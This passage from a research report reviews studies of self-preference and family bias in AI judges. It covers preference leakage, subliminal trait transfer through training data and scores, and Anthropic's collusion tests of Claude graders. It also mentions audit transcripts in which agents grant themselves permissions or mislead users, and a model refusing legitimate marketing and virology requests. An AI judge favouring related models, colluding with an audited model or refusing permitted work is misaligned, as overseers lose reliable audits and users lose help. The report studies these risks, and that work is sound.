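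Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier lines of research, including Chen and colleagues' work and an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues on whether models recognise their own writing. The results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval show the control's effect. The middle column of figures is the difference between the other two.

| Judge | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Difference |
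|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model's votes were effectively random, and it had no self-preference. The larger models gave themselves less unearned credit in total, but a larger share of it was specific to their own answers. This reverses the reassuring conclusion about model size. A developer who replaces a small judge with a large one will get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may favour the judge's own model.

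Roytburg and colleagues describe their main figure, 89.6%, in two ways, so it is not fully clear how much of the measured bias disappears. In the abstract, it is the share of "total self-preference probability mass" covered by the results that stay statistically significant. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty explains. The conclusion matches the introduction, with only 10.4% exceeding the control.

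The results support the introduction's figure, which is the unweighted average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 tests, excluding four on news summaries, so a test with 20 questions counts as much as one with 2,000. In 16 of the 50, the reduction is more than 100% because the judge voted for the other model's losing answer more often than for its own. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%. So in a typical test, most of the unearned credit comes from poor judgement that would have benefited any inferior answer.

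Self-preference remains statistically significant in 28 of the 54 tests. Some of the other tests had too few questions to detect it, as in maths, where strong models get few problems wrong. Qwen2.5 7B's remaining preference of 9.4 points in maths, based on 29 questions, falls just short of significance. More of the effect remains when answers are open-ended. The control removed an average of 99% of the unearned credit in maths, but 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on questions that test truthfulness.

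The control has weaknesses on such questions. Other models decided which answers had lost, and one losing answer can be worse than another. The control could also hide family preference, because if the substitute answer comes from a related model that the judge also favours, the subtraction removes that favouritism along with the bad judging.

### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

When Claude Opus grades Claude Sonnet, the concern is that it will favour a model from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated this bias by ensuring that no judge scored its own output. The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. A judge from each family compared the answers in all six possible pairings of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4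 = 9,312 judgments.

Each comparison is worth one point. An answer that wins in both orders gets the whole point, and if the verdict changes with the order, each answer gets half. A family's support from a judge is its average points against its three opponents. Each judge awards six points per prompt, and each family's total is divided by three, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

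The natural test for family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, so Qwen seems to have an advantage of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge is strongly biased towards its own family and the Yi judge is fair.

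But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so even a fair judge would have given Qwen more support. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen an average of 0.544, which is 0.076 less than the Qwen judge did. They gave Yi an average of 0.421, which is also 0.076 less than the Yi judge did. The two judges favoured their relatives equally. If each judge has a row in a table and each family of answers a column, the misleading comparison runs along a row and the correct one runs down a column:

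| Family | Support from related judge | Related judge's average for other families | Row difference | Other judges' average for this family | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

(Llama's column difference is off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

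A little algebra shows why the row comparison fails. Write a judge's support for a family as

support = 0.5 + strength + affinity

where strength is how good the family's answers are according to all the judges, and affinity is the extra support from this particular judge. Strengths are deviations from the average, so they add up to zero, and the other three families' average strength is minus one third of the family's own. The same holds for affinities, both along rows and down columns. The two comparisons therefore come to

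row difference = 4/3 × (strength + affinity)

column difference = 4/3 × affinity

A family's strength does not affect the column difference, because all the judges are grading the same family's answers. When the differences are averaged over the four families, the strengths cancel, so the row and column averages are both 0.067. The row comparison therefore gives the correct average family preference but attributes it to the wrong families.

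That overall figure means a model family gets 6.7 percentage points more support from a related judge than from an unrelated one, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. This is large compared with the gaps between competing models. When Awuni and colleagues checked AlpacaEval's leaderboard in May 2026, the typical gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points, and only one of the nine gaps was larger than 6.7. The leaderboard measures something different, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

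Changing the judge controls for quality that all the judges can see, but not for quality that only a related judge recognises. If Yi's answers had real virtues that only the Yi judge noticed, the column difference would look the same as favouritism. To test for this, Awuni and colleagues had researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. After the team excluded one rater for careless work, the other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 were usable.

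On those pairs, the log-odds of a judge supporting an answer were 0.370 higher when the answer came from the judge's own family, which multiplies the odds by about 1.45. Controlling for the human verdict raised this figure slightly, to 0.382. It should have fallen if judges from the same family were simply better at recognising good answers. The two raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so their verdicts are a rough measure of quality and could have missed smaller differences.

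The text's predictability accounts for more of the family effect. Judges typically assigned each token a probability of about 50% in a related model's answer and 25% in an unrelated model's. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a regression that already controlled for measured quality, length and style, the family effect dropped by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that predictability causes the favouritism, since whatever makes an answer predictable to a judge may also make the judge rate it highly.

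The order of the answers affected these judges more clearly than family did. In 55.4% of the pairs, the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Guessing can't explain this rate, because a judge that picks a given answer with probability *p* each time reverses itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge reversed itself in 78.8% of pairs, so it was mostly choosing by position.

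Reversed verdicts count as ties, which favour neither side, so more than half the data contributed nothing to the 6.7 points. Among the pairs with a stable verdict, the advantage for models from the judge's own family was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating this as the true figure, because the stable pairs come disproportionately from some judges, especially Qwen. The result still suggests that correcting a judge's sensitivity to order could reveal more family preference than it showed before.

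### Newer models

The effect persists in models newer than Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are from 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 620 questions that practising physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the names of the models that wrote them.

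On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. The other seven judges always included one relative of the model that wrote the answer. If relatives also favour the answer, the comparison slightly understates how much higher a model ranks its own answer than unrelated judges do.

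*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used a different design, seems to contradict this. It tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if its scores were within 0.25 of each other. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three did neither. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them regardless of which answer came first in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so least, in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%.

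The baseline is the rate at which a given answer wins in both orders, measured on pairs in which the judge wrote neither answer. Each consistent verdict has one winner and one loser, so over all such pairs the baseline is half the rate of consistent verdicts. It corrects for order effects but does not account for the judge's taste. If all models preferred longer answers than Claude writes in direct comparisons, Claude would appear biased against itself when it was only agreeing with the other models.

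This is another row comparison, with quality matched as closely as two model graders could manage. Comparing Claude's verdicts with other judges' verdicts on the same pairs would show whether Claude was unusually hard on its own answers. Without that comparison, the negative figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is weak evidence that Claude judges are safe to use on Claude. Ansari and colleagues made the comparison for the later Sonnet 5 and found that it favoured its own answers.

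### Do yes-or-no criteria help?

A judge has less freedom when it only has to say whether an answer meets a specific criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this removes the bias, using criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to write without commas. For each of 12 judges, they looked at the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. Their measure is a ratio:

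self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes on its own answers / average rate of wrong passes on unrelated models' answers

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. Being lenient to every model doesn't raise the ratio, because it increases both rates.

On the instruction-following test, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but few of the differences were statistically significant. The ratios were larger for computer programs, where the criteria were tests that the code had to pass. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. An accurate judge can have such a high ratio because it makes so few mistakes about other models' code. For example, a judge would have a ratio of 20 if it wrongly marked as passed 0.5% of the tests that other models' programs failed and 10% of the tests that its own programs failed.

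This bias could arise without favouritism. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when it writes a program, it may misinterpret the problem in the same way when it judges the program. This is an extreme case of an error shared by judge and subject, since both are the same model. Pombal and colleagues say that the bias remains after controlling for item difficulty and judge quality, but the effect of a misinterpretation specific to one model could also remain after those controls.

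HealthBench's criteria are more often matters of opinion, and Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the correct answer. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and overestimated its own score by about 4 points. Across all the judges, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93, which suggests no self-preference, but it was one of the five voting models and GPT-5 was not, which favoured Sonnet. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that using such a panel understates the bias.

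### From answer quality to behaviour

In nearly all these experiments, judges assess whether an answer is correct, helpful or complete. People who audit behaviour want to know whether a model flattered or deceived the user, and the size of the effect may be quite different for those judgements.

Some evidence suggests that self-preference would be smaller in behavioural audits, most of which score one transcript at a time. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when a judge compared two answers directly than when it scored them separately. The 6.7 points in Awuni and colleagues' experiment come from direct comparisons, so they can't be converted into points on a scale from 1 to 10.

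On HealthBench, however, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault and take away points if the judge finds it in the answer. Rubrics for sycophancy and deception consist mainly of such criteria. For the ice-delivery plan, the judge has to decide whether the assistant gave the plan undeserved praise, so a judge that favours the assistant can help it just by overlooking that praise.

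A few studies have tested whole conversations. Ansari and colleagues also had their eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a model from a ninth family, Mistral, as the patient. The judges ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, about half the effect for single answers. The effect did not clearly change as the conversations got longer, but even the longest had only four replies from the doctor, and the judges were still grading medical quality.

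*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) is closer to everyday chatbot use. It used Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 to judge how well models handled customers' complaints. After adjustment for differences in how the judges used the rating scale, every judge favoured its own family most. Differences in quality can't explain the whole pattern, because four families can't all be the best. GPT-5 had by far the smallest preference, so judges may differ widely in how much they favour their own family.

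In Anthropic's first Petri results, GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. The results concern the kind of behaviour this report covers, but they include no human ratings of the same transcripts.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful replies in simulated counselling, found no family effect, but its test could hardly have detected one. It used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same replies. The two agreed on 60% of the replies by GPT-3.5 and 62% of those by Gemini 2.5, and the paper takes the similar rates as evidence against self-preference. But if each judge were equally lenient towards models from its own family, agreement would fall equally for both families, and the rates would still be similar. A better test would compare how often each judge called each family's replies harmful.

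Model judges' scores for sycophancy have very rarely been tested directly against human ratings. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) makes this comparison for advice about romantic relationships. Gemini 3 Flash's scores were closer to the human scores for GPT-5 Mini's replies than for its own. GPT-5 Mini's scores were closer for its own replies than for Gemini's, which *Sweet Talkers* interprets as self-preference. But matching human scores more closely isn't favouritism. A judge that favoured its own replies would score them as less sycophantic than people did, and by a wider margin than for other models' replies.

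## How shared training reaches the verdict

The eight judges in Ansari and colleagues' medical test ranked their own answers higher even though they didn't see which model had written each one. The preference must therefore have come from something in the text, which was probably a result of training. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to trace this in a commercial model, so researchers have built small versions of the training process using data they control. Some of these experiments measure a judge's verdicts directly. Others show only that a habit can pass from one model to another, so applying them to judges is an inference.

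### Training on another model's answers

Developers often train a weaker model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. If the teacher later judges the student, it is grading habits the student learned from it.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all old models now. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts. For each set of answers, the team trained a separate copy of two smaller pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. One copy of Mistral was GPT-4o's student, for example, and another was Gemini's. These two students answered the same test questions, and GPT-4o and Gemini each compared their answers.

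On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student only 36.8%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, compared with 44.9% from GPT-4o. Li and colleagues turn such figures into a leakage score by calculating each student's relative gain from having its own teacher as judge:

gain = (win rate from its own teacher − average of the two judges' win rates) / average of the two judges' win rates

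For GPT-4o's student, the average is 45.95%, so the gain is 9.15 / 45.95, or 19.9%. For Gemini's student, the gain is 9.15 / 54.05, or 16.9%. The leakage score is the mean of the two gains, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the plain gap between the judges, which here is 18.3 points.

Both judges compare the same answers, so differences in the students' quality largely cancel, as they do in Awuni and colleagues' comparison of judges. The score doesn't show which judge is biased, because it would be the same if GPT-4o were fair and Gemini caused the whole gap. When three people compared answers to 100 of the questions, their votes suggested that Gemini was the most biased of the three judges and Llama the least.

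The team later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge. These are the average scores over two sets of test questions:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

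Judges with scores near zero may still be biased. If GPT-4o and Llama both liked the same style, they would agree about which student was better, and the score would miss their shared bias. The scores are also approximate. Rewording the judging prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% on one of the two question sets.

Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

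| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4o wrote, GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series (GPT-4o wrote, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged) | 2.8% |

Direct descent mattered far more than having the same developer. In the second row, GPT-4o's student wrote the training data for a new student, and GPT-4o favoured the new student almost as strongly as it had favoured the first. The 2.8% may be partly due to weaker judges, since a judge that often guesses gives every student close to half the wins. When Claude grades Claude, it therefore matters most whether the judge, or a model descended from it, wrote some of the subject's training data.

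Mixing the teacher's synthetic answers with human-written text or text from other models reduced the leakage, but the team found no safe threshold. The leakage score rose with the share of the teacher's answers. Leakage was smallest for mathematics and larger for writing and programming. This suggests that audits of flattery, which also lack an answer key, may be prone to leakage.

The judges didn't need to recognise their students. When Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%, where guessing would give 50%. But the students' training had left a detectable mark on the text. A small text classifier that the team trained on the students' answers could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

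Style accounted for much of that mark. Leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, and to 9.8% when it neutralised their formatting instead. The rewriting model may also have given both students' answers a common style of its own, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any single feature. Chen and colleagues also found that both the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data affect self-preference.

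Of the ways shared training can affect a verdict, this one has the strongest experimental support. But the experiments looked at judgements of answer quality, so extending their results to flattery or deception is an inference.

### Text the judge finds predictable

A judge might also favour a reply because the reply resembles what the judge would have written. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

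perplexity = 1 / geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens

A reply about the ice-delivery plan could open with "Great idea" or "Check costs". If the judge gives "Great" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "idea" 0.5, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 2, as if each token had been one of two equally likely options. If the judge gives "Check" 0.02 and then gives "costs" 0.5, the geometric mean is √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. A judge that has learned to open with compliments will give the first opening a lower perplexity, so it will reward flattery if it rewards predictability.

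Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that as a language model it couldn't see the objects around the user before giving a list. GPT-3.5 gave only a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 as judge preferred its own. GPT-4 had presumably learned this kind of disclaimer in training, and as judge it didn't count the disclaimer against its own reply.

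As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues treat the difference, 0.52, as self-preference, which probably overstates the bias. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people choose the wrong reply 10% of the time. They will prefer the other model's reply 18 times, and 9 of those choices will be mistakes. An unbiased judge that always picked the better reply would agree with people in 9 of those 18 pairs, and in 81 of the 82 where they preferred GPT-4's. Its measured self-preference would be 0.49.

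The perplexity analysis is more informative, although it excluded GPT-4, whose token probabilities were unavailable. Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, and checked how often each judge and the human voters chose the first reply. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. So did several Llama models that had written none of the replies. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written either reply. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text, since a model's own text is usually the most familiar to it.

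A related model's text should then benefit too, and in Awuni and colleagues' experiment predictability did account for much of the family effect.

Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, judges still wrongly passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models' on programming tasks. On HealthBench, the ratio was only 1.03, which is close to no preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between relative perplexity and preference, so perplexity explained about 9% to 16% of the variation. A judge's preference for English over Chinese remained when the difference in perplexity was held constant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*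 (2026) points out that familiarity can't explain why scores change when researchers alter only the author's name shown beside a text.

The evidence on familiarity is only correlational. It shows that many judges favour predictable text, but the claim that predictability causes family preference is an inference until someone tests it directly. Awuni and colleagues say that such a test would vary a reply's predictability while keeping its quality fixed.

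### Habits carried by unrelated data

Experiments on *subliminal learning*, the transfer of a trait through data that don't mention it, suggest that deleting every undeserved compliment from the synthetic answers before training on them might not be enough to prevent these problems.

Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. They gave a teacher model a liking for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out whatever broke the required format, which was 23% to 38% of the number data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). A student model trained on the remaining data acquired the same liking, although the data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to start from the same model.

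A more recent experiment shows how much the starting model matters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to love cats, wrote a million number sequences. A student built on the same Qwen model then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each of these settings had only one run, but smaller runs with two repetitions showed the same gap.

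Cloud and colleagues' theory attributes the gap to the parameters the two models share. Giving the teacher a preference for cats changes many parameters, which also affect the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same parameters can match those numbers by changing its parameters in a similar direction, which also gives it the preference. In an unrelated model, the changes that best reproduce the numbers have little effect on its preference for cats.

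*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examines this in a small network. A teacher network learns to read handwritten digits. A student with the same random starting values then trains on images of random noise, using only the teacher's three spare outputs, which have nothing to do with digits. It still learns something about reading digits, which the paper attributes to the shared starting values. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation for language models. A trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model, so data generated by a different model pushes a student along it less reliably.

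The shared starting model now looks like a strong advantage for transfer, but not a requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students that shared different things with their teachers. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did:

| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Typical gain among those affected |
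|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial judge. Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that a different starting model gives full protection. The advantage of a shared model also disappeared under another training method, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token. With this method, a liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which rivals usually can't get from each other's closed models, so traits are more likely to spread this way within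 one company.

If Anthropic builds a judge and a subject from the same base model and trains one on the other's outputs, a habit could pass between them that no filter on the text would catch. This inference depends on two untested assumptions: that a taste for excessive praise spreads in the same way as a liking for cats, and that a model with this taste also overlooks excessive praise when it grades. The experiments above measured what the student models preferred, not how they graded.

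### One standard for subject, judge and rubric

A judge can also share the faults of the model it grades because both learned from the same written description of good behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude using a published *constitution*, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports how well several Claude models followed that constitution.

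Anthropic picked 40 areas in which the constitution's advice is specific enough to differ from what a generally well-behaved model would do. An investigator model then built conversations that forced the subject to choose between the two, producing about 1,000 transcripts for each subject. The judge was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It scored each transcript on 15 scales from −3 (a clear violation) to +3 (complete alignment), with the relevant passages of the constitution in its prompt.

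Mythos Preview scored higher than Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 15 scales, including overall spirit of the constitution. On the other seven, it was statistically tied with the next-best model. The judge therefore didn't rank its close relative, the ordinary Opus 4.6, first. It also found faults in Mythos Preview. The lowest-scoring transcripts included refusals to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product and to discuss published virology research. In others, the model gave way when a user kept questioning whether its values were its own.

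These are faults by the constitution's own standard, which discourages needless caution. The judge is much less likely to find a fault in the standard itself. One of the scales measures whether Claude treats its existence as "genuinely novel" when its nature comes up. Some philosophers would say that it should, and others would say this exaggerates what a language model is. A high score shows that Claude does what Anthropic asked, but not whether Anthropic asked for the right thing. The problem is worse here because Anthropic chose the areas where its constitution departs from ordinary good behaviour, which are probably where outsiders are most likely to disagree with it.

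Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may inherit the judge's biases, and that a model that reasons like its judge may score well "for reasons unrelated to constitutional adherence". It doesn't think this had a large effect, and cites a test for self-preference in the Opus 4.6 system card. Such a test can show whether the judge favours Claude's text over other text, but not whether the constitution is right, since a judge with no favouritism would apply the same passages.

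Switching to GPT as the judge would only partly help. GPT didn't learn from Anthropic's constitution in the way Claude did, so it might read an ambiguous passage differently, but its prompt would still include that passage as the definition of a good reply. It is documented that the subject, judge and rubric in the current setup all draw on the constitution. The claim that this hides faults from the judge is an inference, though it follows almost logically where the constitution itself is at fault.

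### When a judge's scores train the next model

In the same system card, Anthropic describes each of these graders as targeting a part of the constitution "concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal". Graders like these could therefore easily be used to train a model as well as to grade it, though this description doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was trained on their scores.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several replies to one prompt. A judge scores them, and the training makes the better replies more likely. What counts is each reply's advantage over the others:

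advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the assistant writes four replies to the ice-delivery plan. All four mention the missing vans, and two add an undeserved compliment. A judge with a very slight bias toward compliments scores the plain replies 8.0 and the flattering ones 8.1. The average is 8.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 for the plain replies and +1 for the flattering ones. Scores of 4 and 8 would have given the same advantages, so when replies are otherwise equal, this method lets a tiny bias affect training as strongly as a large one.

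Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's hidden preference can reach a student through scores alone. The students, two small models (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B), wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's own base model that had been given a preference for one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by how probable it found the list. The students saw only their own writing. Kim and Choi compared each student with an otherwise identical student whose judge preferred a different animal, in 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals.

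In 17 of the 48 combinations, the student's preference clearly moved towards its judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and few students named different animals in their answers. In two combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. The shift disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before. This is good evidence that the judge's preference caused the shift.

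The effect depended on the judge and student being very closely related. When Kim and Choi used a judge from the other family, no combination passed their test. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the student's own family also failed in every combination they tried. These judges had hidden preferences too, but the lists that reflected them didn't move the student in the right direction. A large Claude judge and a small Claude subject might be equally mismatched if they have different base models.

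Kim and Choi then used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed a clear effect, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's preference, so a developer can't assume that a student will copy its judge. The judges' scores also measured predictability rather than how well an answer met a rubric. The experiment therefore shows that scores can carry a hidden preference, but not how much of one an ordinary audit judge would pass on.

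Judges can also train students by choosing between two answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges passed traits to neutral students this way, even though each choice carries only one bit. The main experiments used the judge's token probabilities, and the paper calls its tests with written verdicts preliminary. Li and colleagues trained students on the choices of GPT-4o and Gemini, then had the same two models judge them. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students had learned from the judges' own answers.

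Over several generations, these errors could sustain themselves. A judge that overlooks polite flattery rewards it in the next model, which may overlook it too when it becomes the judge. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed hidden traits along chains of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs. Traits that reached the first student model faded only slowly in later ones. The chains included no judges, so the full loop remains an inference, though experiments support its separate steps.

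The loop also causes a simpler problem, even without hidden signals. If a judge's scores helped train a model, a high score from that judge mainly shows that the training worked and is no longer independent evidence that the behaviour is good.

### Telling the routes apart from outside

An outsider can't inspect secret training data, but can change the judge, the rubric or the wording of a reply and see whether the score moves. Each route predicts a different result:

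| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Have the judge grade open models whose makers say which model wrote their training data | The judge favours its own students, whichever company made them |
| Familiar text | Reword replies in an unfamiliar style, and have people confirm that the quality is the same | The judge's extra credit shrinks |
| Shared standard | Keep the judge, but replace the developer's rubric with one by outsiders | The judge starts to flag the fault |
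| Training on the judge's scores | Have the same judge and human raters score several generations of a model | The judge's scores improve and the human ratings don't |

The ice-delivery transcript shows how the tests work together. Careful readers would give it a 7 for sycophancy, but suppose a Claude judge using Anthropic's rubric gives it a 4. If Claude's score rises to 7 under a rubric written by small-business advisers, Anthropic's rubric was the problem. If Claude still gives a 4 while an unrelated judge gives a 7 under both rubrics, Claude's training is the more likely cause. The outsider can then have a person reword the assistant's replies, keeping the praise and still not mentioning the vans. If Claude's score rises to 7, that would suggest that familiar phrasing had lowered the original score. If it stays at 4, Claude probably doesn't count that much praise as a fault, whatever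 the wording.

Tests of a model's text can also give clues about its ancestry. Kuai and colleagues cite work showing that a student's outputs often contain identifiable traces of its teacher, even when researchers can't see inside the teacher. Li and colleagues' classifier relied on such traces, but it was trained on examples from students whose teachers were known. A commercial model may have learned from many models and many people, which would make the traces harder to separate. Outsiders also have difficulty measuring how predictable a text is to a judge, because this requires token probabilities that developers of closed models often withhold.

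None of these tests would show how Claude came to overlook the praise. It could have learned this from another model's answers, from human raters who enjoyed compliments, or from data that never mentioned praise, and the score would be 4 in every case. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need Anthropic to disclose which models and people wrote or scored the training data, at least to an auditor in confidence.

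## What hiding the author's identity removes, and what it leaves

Removing the author's name from a transcript is an easy and obvious remedy for a judge that favours its own family, but it works only if the judge responds to the name. A judge may give extra credit because a label says that Claude wrote the reply, or because the style is familiar, even without a label. It may also share a standard with the author, such as treating warm praise as always kind, in which case it would approve the same praise from anyone. Blinded judging removes the label but leaves the familiar style and the shared standard in place. In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, for example, the judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names.

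### The name on the transcript

Researchers can measure the effect of a name by changing only the label on a text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran an early version of this test in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They showed models pairs of news summaries labelled with their sources, then swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

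Those models are very old now, but Anthropic runs a similar test on recent Claude models because it uses Claude judges to score its behavioural audits. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the risk as collusion. A Claude judge might recognise the subject as another Claude model and score it leniently, on purpose or by accident.

In the test, a grader reads records of an AI agent at work. In some, the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The grader scores how safely the agent behaved on a ten-point scale, and the prompt labels each record as the work of either Claude or another developer's model. A small Claude model actually produced all the records, and Anthropic made sure that it wasn't one of the graders, so no grader read its own work. The name effect is the average score under the Claude label minus the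 average score under the other label.

Anthropic has repeated the test in later system cards, and the results so far are:

| Grader | Extra credit when the label says Claude |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the prompt reminds the grader that it is Claude |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
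| Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 points |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Mythos 5 | None significant |

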